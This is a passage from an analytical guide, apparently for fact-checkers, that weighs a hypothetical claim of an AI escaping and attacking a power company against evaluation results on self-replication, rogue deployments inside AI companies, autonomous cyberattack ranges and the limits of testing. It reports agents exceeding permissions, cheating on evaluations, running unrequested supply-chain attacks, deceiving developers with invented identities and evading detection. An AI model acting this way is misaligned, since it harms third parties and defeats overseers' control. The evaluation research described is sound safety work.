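This chain comes closest to the claim that a system copied itself to computers abroad, so that part of the announcement can't be dismissed as science fiction. But the researchers had supplied every machine, with suitable processors, a known weakness and an address the agent could reach. Few servers on the internet have processors that can run such a model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside a test is probably finding ones that are also reachable and vulnerable. They did not test whether an agent could do this, or whether the copies could survive a defender.

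### What a self-sustaining population would need

For a population of copies to grow, each copy has to produce, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. A simple way to write this is:

R = a × s × L

Here, a is the number of suitable machines a copy finds each day, s is its chance of installing itself on each, and L is how many days it lasts. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

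Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, so suppose that each copy lasts ten days. At the 6% success rate from the third link, a copy would need to find about 1.7 suitable machines a day to replace itself. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, it would need one every three days. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make in the tests, so speed is not the main constraint. Nobody has measured a, the rate at which a copy finds suitable machines. The success rate, s, is probably lower outside the tests because real servers have defences.

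An AI system that rents computers instead of breaking into them has to earn money. Renting the single processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year for one copy running continuously.

METR had expected money to be a serious obstacle for rogue AI agents, but *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) concluded that it probably wasn't. For example, METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thought that agents could obtain processors without a legitimate business, and it saw no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a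 machine-written summary, adds that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents.

In this analysis, METR examined what competent agents could do and did not report that any existing agent could do it. Taking 5% of a criminal market means competing with experienced criminals while banks and police try to stop the fraud. In the one direct test of earning power, METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of its four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Four runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, and the test did not involve fraud. Still, a checker should want strong evidence before believing that an escaped system is covering its own costs.

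Some of the organisations best placed to test replication have given it less priority. Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a threshold for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it in 2024 and, according to Air and colleagues, removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. According to PulseAugur, METR also set aside a specific threshold for rogue replication in favour of testing more general abilities such as adaptation. These choices may have good reasons, but they make it harder to find a recent test that matches a claim about self-copying.

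### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR uses "rogue deployment" to mean agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can run on the computers of the company that built the model. This makes it easier to start than the escape in the invented announcement, because the agents don't have to find or pay for other machines.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning, and the companies shared private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

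To start a rogue deployment, an agent has to take roughly as much computing power as the employee it works for can use, set up machines to run more agents, and avoid casual notice. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found agents at four companies could do all of this. METR's evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own experience. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

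Those weaknesses matter most once someone investigates. The agents would have to keep their access, set up backups and communicate without leaving obvious traces, perhaps for weeks. If investigators compared the agents' explanations with billing records and logs, all of them would have to be consistent. In METR's tests, agents made obvious mistakes and gave justifications that didn't hold up. 80,000 Hours also describes a set of 32 strategies for avoiding detection, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones. The set is small, but an agent that can't recognise a good plan is unlikely to devise one and follow it for a month.

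The full report states that the agents could not have hidden a deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes this passage.

This is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and the arrangement had weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, including which unflattering claims to leave out. However, the companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

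It's also uncertain how far the verdict applies outside an AI company. Copies on hundreds of unrelated computers would be more likely to survive because no single owner could investigate them all. But they would lose the free computing power and ready-made access that made a small deployment plausible. Citing METR to show that authorities could easily remove escaped copies goes beyond what METR found.

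Evidence about motive, or propensity, is mixed. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents often cheated or exceeded their permissions to finish a hard task, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sees early signs of deception and of models recognising their situation. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the report's 2026 edition, he says several such concerns had been only theoretical a year earlier. These signs are a reason to take loss of control seriously, but none involves a population of copies maintaining itself.

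METR's verdict also covers only agents from February and March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which at least showed that agents could act outside their own company. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It later investigated a different question at Anthropic, how much AI is speeding up AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, the earlier verdict is weak evidence about an unreleased model in December.

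### Matching a claim to the record

The wording of a claim matters a great deal. A claim that a system "copied itself" could describe something small models managed in 2024, but no published test has shown a system "still running despite every effort to stop it". The table covers only ability.

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It copied its files | Within reach since at least 2024, and not alarming by itself | The Fudan agents went further than this |
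| It started a working copy on a machine it could already use | Within reach, even for small open-weight models | 11 of 32 systems did so in the tests by Pan and colleagues |
| It broke into a poorly protected server and installed a working model | Within reach if the server has suitable processors | Up to 81% of runs in the tests by Air and colleagues |
| Its copies made further copies | Within reach across a few prepared machines, but untested on the open internet | Three links in a chain, also from Air and colleagues |
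| A closed model got its own weights out of its developer | Unsettled | A top score of 80% on simplified tasks from the AI Security Institute |
| It earns enough to pay for its own computers | Doubtful, though the evidence is thin | No earnings in four runs, as 80,000 Hours reports |
| It is running on a small scale inside its developer without permission | Plausible since early 2026 | The judgement of METR after access to four companies |
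| It has spread widely across the internet | Untested | No measurement of how many suitable machines an agent can find |
| It survives a determined shutdown effort | Implausible for early-2026 agents inside their developer, and untested for copies elsewhere | The judgement of METR, which newer models may have overtaken |

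## Tests of whether AI systems can carry out large cyberattacks alone

The invented announcement also says that the escaped system disabled a power company's network. In January 2026 a checker would have had good reason to doubt this, because no model was known to have completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company network that nobody was defending. By December, two models could take over a much better protected network in every run they finished. But no security staff fought back in these simulations, and most involved no industrial equipment. Whether an AI system could have done what the government says therefore depends on how well the company was defended and whether the electricity went off.

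### From single challenges to whole networks

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its challenges at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Success at the apprentice level rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the British science ministry, DSIT. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

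These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that they are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one for someone checking a claim. A system that can't exploit a single prepared weakness is very unlikely to manage a whole attack, but a system that succeeds may still fail to link the steps together.

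AISI now also uses cyber ranges, where the agent has to carry out an entire attack. The Last Ones simulates a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* counts seven steps in it. Zero Energy, the newest of the three, is a company network with much stronger protection. AISI has reported these results:

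| Reported | Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
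| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones had no active defenders and no defensive software. The agent started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a run that would have alerted a real company's security staff counted the same as one that would not have. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

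With only ten runs each, the success rates are rough. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with one from 26% to 88%. These runs alone don't establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, although its success on Cooling Tower suggests it was. Opus 4.6 never finished but got halfway on average, so its step counts are more informative than its completions.

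The results are also a rough check on METR's curve, which predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, the curve predicts about a 45% chance of success on a 20-hour task. The two versions of the model succeeded in 30% and 60% of their runs. This is weak confirmation because there were so few runs, but it suggests that the curve is a reasonable guide to attacks on networks with nobody defending them.

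OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, and Anthropic makes Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. So when a claim doesn't name the system, a checker can no longer narrow the possibilities to one developer.

### A network with better protection

The Zero Energy range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the computers. In an earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no such route and that the models found their own.

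The agents had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

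Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra performs on this network, but much weaker evidence of how well it would perform on others. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

Several features of the test helped the models. A configuration error let them reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI had also switched off a Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its warnings.

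Other features may have made the attack harder than many real ones. The simulated company had no ordinary users and none of the neglected old systems that real networks accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, thinks the network may be more secure than many live ones. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. It's hard to say whether that difference made the attack easier or harder.

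Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. The two views are compatible because companies vary widely in how well they protect and monitor their networks.

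The tests had no security team. This matters a great deal for a company that watches its network around the clock, since even the fastest run would have given defenders more than five hours to notice something, but it matters less for a company that would have noticed nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack would take less than a day, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days, though an agent that sets off many alarms might be detected sooner than a typical human intruder.

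### How fast a verdict of "implausible" expires

AISI also estimates cyber time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that over a third of the task lengths come from timing human experts and the rest from expert estimates. Each model may use 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. The lower limit makes models from different years comparable, but AISI says it understates what the newest ones can do.

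In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

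The 4.7-month estimate is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks. The main problem is that AISI's tasks are too short to show how long a job would have to be before Mythos Preview usually failed. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and the model completed all six every time.

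Suppose that a claimed act is k times as long as the best measured horizon, and that the horizon doubles every D months. The time until the horizon catches up, in months, is:

D × log2(k)

If an act is ten times as long as the horizon, the horizon would reach that length in about 27 months at the older doubling time and 16 months at the newer one. Both periods are short enough that a checker would need to revisit the verdict.

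In practice, the verdict may be out of date much sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. The Last Ones range takes a human 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Reaching that length would take 50 months if the horizon doubled every eight months, or 29 months if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

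The comparison is uneven because Mythos Preview completed the range in only three of ten runs and could use 40 times as many tokens. But using an 80% horizon to dismiss a claim involves the same uneven comparison, because the claim is usually that a system succeeded once, and that system may have had no tight limit on how much computing it could use.

Even AISI misjudged how fast models would improve. Engadget reports that it spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The April verdict on Cooling Tower was overturned in May by results from a newer version of the same model. A checker who waits for a developer to announce a new product may therefore miss a real change.

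A verdict needs a date and the name of the best system tested, such as "no model that AISI had tested by February 2026 had completed an attack like this". Readers can then see how old the verdict is if somebody repeats it in November. The government's claim about the power company's office network would have been implausible in January 2026, but by December the same claim would be close to a published test result.

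### What OpenAI's Critical level means

OpenAI rates its models' cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra belonged at the level above, "Critical". On 1 September, Astra became the first model it rated Critical.

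OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough:

1. The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real and critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
2. The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

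The evidence OpenAI describes fits the first condition better than the second. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer and, separately, gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

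OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a reputation for powerful models can attract customers. But the rating also obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Outside tests also found a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes giving the model objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness.

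An official could truthfully say that the developer of an escaped model rates its hacking ability as critical. That rating would make a break-in at the power company easier to believe, but neither condition for it requires a model to keep control of a network against its owners, damage machinery or attack many organisations at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also qualifies the rating with the phrase "with the right tools and access", and an escaped system would have to get both for itself.

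Safeguards can make a public model much less dangerous than it appears in tests. AISI switched them off for the Zero Energy runs, while OpenAI trains the public version to refuse harmful requests and surrounds it with software that can block requests or stop a task. If someone claims that a customer's agent went out of control, the checker should ask how it got past these safeguards. A copy that had escaped from the company would keep its trained refusals but probably not the surrounding software. Tests without safeguards therefore match the invented announcement more closely.

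### An attack that nobody requested

The range results show what agents can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether agents would attack targets outside their assignment. It gave models a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether they carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra also invented identities to deceive developers or to argue against accurate security reviews.

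These percentages measure propensity and ability together, because a model has to attempt the attack and also succeed at it:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Both probabilities on the right must be at least as large as the one on the left. So Astra attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of these runs, and at least 29.2% of its attempts succeeded. It may have tried in every run and usually failed, or tried in about a third of them and nearly always succeeded. GPT-5.5's score of zero is even less informative, because the model may not have tried or may have tried and failed. AISI found that Astra engaged in unrequested attack activity more often than the other two models, so its higher score probably doesn't come from greater skill alone.

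OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. The company gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI's result is an example of this. How often a model misbehaves can change greatly with the task and the temptation, so finding no misbehavior in one test is weak evidence against a claim about a different situation.

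The instructions also mattered. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A checker looking at a real claim should therefore ask for the whole exchange, because an attack that looks unprompted in a summary may have followed a vague reply that the system read as consent.

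The rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may act differently if it notices it is in a simulation. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity. It thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and agents under test had attacked real targets in July, including Hugging Face.

Smaller violations are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The fact that nobody told an AI system to attack is therefore no longer a good reason to reject a claim that it did. But the agents in these tests were already working on security tasks, so the results give much less support to a claim that an agent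 writing reports or answering customers suddenly decided to attack a power company.

### Power supplies and many targets

If only the power company's office computers stopped working, a late-2026 system of Astra's ability could have done this, provided the company was poorly defended or nobody was responding to alarms. Zero Energy is a better guide here than the 12.5% that METR's curve gave Mythos Preview for a 160-hour attack, because it tested newer models on a whole network. It still isn't an exact match, since taking administrative control of a network is different from disabling it, although an attacker with that control could probably do a lot of damage.

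If the company had a capable security team, results from AISI's published ranges can't confirm or rule out the claim. A checker should call it untested and ask what the team saw. Defenders who were working during a 15-hour attack should have alarms, records or at least an explanation of why they noticed nothing.

If the government means that customers lost electricity, Cooling Tower is the AISI range closest to its claim. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that an agent can complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

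But Cooling Tower was small and undefended, and a lasting power cut is much harder to cause. The company's engineers would be trying to restore the supply during the attack. They might disconnect the affected computers, operate equipment by hand or send crews to the site. An agent could complete the range without having to defeat such efforts for hours or days. A brief interruption at one badly protected site is therefore easier to believe than a week without power, which the test results don't directly support. Customers can confirm a power cut without knowing anything about AI.

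The government might go further and claim that the system attacked a hundred power companies at once. A hundred attacks would cost $16,800 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs, so computing costs wouldn't rule this out. An escaped system would still have to find computers to run on, however. A previously unknown flaw in a product that many companies use could give the system access to many networks at once, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that Astra can find such flaws.

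Attempting a hundred attacks is much easier than succeeding at them, though. The companies would have different equipment, weaknesses in their defences and people watching. Haigh estimated only that the newest models might compromise some share of networks, and that share could be small. After the first few attacks, the other companies might also receive a warning. AISI's supply-chain simulation doesn't show whether all the attacks would succeed, because a completed attack there meant getting malicious code into software, and the published rates don't measure how many organisations would have installed it or what would have happened to them. So if the government claims that all hundred networks failed together, it needs evidence from all hundred companies.

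For any version of the claim, the government should be able to explain how the system got in. In The Last Ones, models started with access to the network, and the error in Zero Energy meant they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI plans to run the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network. Until it publishes those results, a checker can't assume that a model that takes over a network from inside could also have reached it from the internet. In a real attack, the company's records of outside connections and logins may show how the intruder entered and whether a person helped it get in.

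## Why test results can understate or overstate real ability

A verdict on the power-company claim can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Testers can miss an ability that a system has, which leads a checker to dismiss true claims. They can also make a task so much easier than the real one that the system looks more dangerous than it is, and the checker then accepts false claims.

### What a failed test proves

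Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on an AI system's abilities but not an upper bound. If a system completes a task in a test, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the system may be too weak, or the testers may have given it poor tools, a bad prompt or too little time.

A test can understate a model's ability if the model lacks good scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work in steps. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

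Barnett and Thiergart think this problem is worse for systems that act on their own. To assess the risk of human misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting results out of a model. An autonomous system might use abilities that no human tester has found. But an escaped system may have less to work with than a tested one. Testers supply tools, a clear goal and plenty of computing power, whereas the system in the invented case would have had to find its own computers.

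Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, are more optimistic about showing that a system can't do something. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and one way to make it is an "inability argument", which holds that the system is too weak to cause one in any realistic setting. For the attack on the power company, such an argument would have to establish five things:

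1. The test tasks are well chosen, so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the attack.
2. The system fails them even after fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of people doing the tasks.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the system has it.
4. The system will stay incapable while people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
5. The testers are about as good as the system and its users at thinking of ways to attack.

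Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by testing easier versions of the task. Ten failed runs with ordinary prompts fall well short of that. Even an argument that meets the standard isn't proof, because the third and fifth conditions rest on judgement, and they admit that researchers don't understand well when fine-tuning works. So Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish a strict upper limit on ability. But they are asking whether society should rely on tests to prevent catastrophes, where even a small chance of error may be unacceptable. A checker has to decide whether a report is likely to be true, and repeated failure under generous conditions is good evidence for deciding that.

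Inability arguments also become less reliable as AI systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rate their potential strength as high but doubt that they will work for much more capable systems. In March 2024 they wrote that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems couldn't escape to an unmonitored server or replicate profitably on the internet. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues produced two years later didn't disprove this, since the researchers had supplied every machine. But after that result, a checker could no longer rely on the 2024 statement without new tests.

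Before METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, it had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk of rogue replication. It then argued that the new model was an incremental improvement, with no important changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover a model built or trained in a substantially different way.

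### How much tests can miss

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The jump from 5% to 71% shows how much it can matter, but newer measurements show smaller effects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly instead of once. Scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart had suggested that newer systems might depend less on special scaffolding. The smaller gains fit that suggestion, though the two studies changed different things and used different tasks.

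Computing budgets can have a larger effect, especially on long tasks. AISI compared the time people need for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete each one. According to The Decoder's summary, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's task. If testers set the same limit for every task, agents run out of tokens on the longest ones first. By this rule, the 160-hour attack would take billions of tokens, but AISI's limit on its cyber ranges was 100 million, so an agent could fail there only because it ran out of tokens.

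The Decoder also reports that AISI's time horizons rose with the token budget. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and roughly four hours at 50 million. Across the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14, a sevenfold difference that is much larger than the factor of 2.3 ErnestScribbler found for errors in METR's human completion times.

How much a model gains from a larger token budget depends on how large the original budget was. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added an average of about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that people already run with up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. On AISI's capture-the-flag hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still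 improving at 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular also found, on separate sets of hacking tasks, that newer models gained more from extra budget than older ones. A limit that was adequate for older models may therefore understate what newer ones can do.

Plotting a model's progress against the tokens it used can help a checker tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it reached the token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it wasn't capable of the attack. If a model gets no further with ten times the tokens, its failure is much better evidence of inability than a single low score.

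Safeguards can also lower a score. Refusals cut Qwen3.5-122B's success rate by more than half in the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version alongside the final one, which should help testers distinguish inability from refusal. Someone checking a claim can then use the result that applies to it.

Nobody has a comparable figure for how much cooperation adds, because most tests use one agent. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among several separate attempts helped least on tasks where an agent changes its environment as it works, as hacking does. But no information passes between separate attempts, so this result doesn't show how much cooperation would help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model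 had made against the same target. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a swarm of agents that sustained an intrusion for several days, and OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale in July 2026. One agent's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence against a claim about hundreds of agents working together.

Test suites also contain few long tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so one changed result moves the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. AISI's hacking suite also has few long tasks, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, scored close to 100% on the suite's longest tasks.

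Models may also recognise that they are in a test or underperform on purpose, which makes a low score less reliable.

### The chance of missing a dangerous ability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a formula for how often a set of tests will miss something. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale from mild to severe and ask whether testers will notice that a system has passed a chosen threshold. The chance that they won't is:

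P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y

y* is the threshold and y is the system's true level, which the testers don't know. r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, or how readily they reveal that a system has reached it. The integral adds up the sensitivity between the threshold and the true level. It leaves out tests below the threshold, because passing them doesn't show that the system has crossed it, and tests above the true level, because the system fails them.

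Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the system is at 10. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. Now suppose the testers have few tests above level 6, so the sensitivity is only 0.1 above that level. The chance of a miss rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. If the threshold were 8 instead, the chance would be exp(−0.1 × 2), or about 82%.

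The same numbers determine how much a failed test should change a checker's mind. If the checker starts with a 50% estimate that the system can carry out an attack of the claimed severity, and the tests detect nothing, the estimate should fall to about 8% with the even set of tests and 29% with the thinner set. With the threshold at 8, it should fall only to 45%, so the tests hardly help. In METR's suite, failures on tasks lasting an hour or two are therefore informative, but there are too few long tasks to provide much evidence about a month-long attack.

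The formula shows why gaps matter, but a checker can't just look up the numbers to put into it. Bova and colleagues examined recent evaluations and concluded that their sensitivity is hard to infer. Using a single scale is also a simplification, since a system can be excellent at hacking but very bad at earning money. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, meaning that a system never passes a test without having the ability.

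### How tests make systems look too capable

AI systems can pass cyber tests using methods that wouldn't work against a power company, partly because most of these tests have no active defenders. AISI described Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking weakly defended systems, but this doesn't show whether it could attack better defended ones.

How much a defender would change the results is uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites the NCSC's observation that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But when AISI had agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. Both can be true if the agents left signs that the product didn't recognise. In the invented case, it would matter which monitoring tools the power company had and whether anyone read the alerts. RAND recommends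 including active defenders in evaluations, which would replace some of this guesswork with measurements.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions. Its benchmark has 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, plus eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. Some of the networks have security software or honeypots, which are decoys that expose an intruder who touches them. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network after breaking in. Agents often missed hidden ways in, set off honeypots and failed to complete long sequences of steps.

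More concrete hints raised those scores to 33.0% and 46.3%. Much of the difficulty was therefore working out where and how to attack, which a real intruder has to do without a tester's help. A score from a test that points the agent to a weakness is weaker evidence for a claim that an AI system found its own way into a power company.

The benchmark also shows that a single test can both understate and overstate ability. Liu and colleagues limited the number of steps each agent could take, which may have lowered the scores. Agents also found real weaknesses that weren't among the benchmark's targets, including an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and some altered their attacks to get past security software. So 31.7% is a reasonable measure of GPT-5.5's reliability at these tasks, but a poor reason to conclude that it couldn't break into a company.

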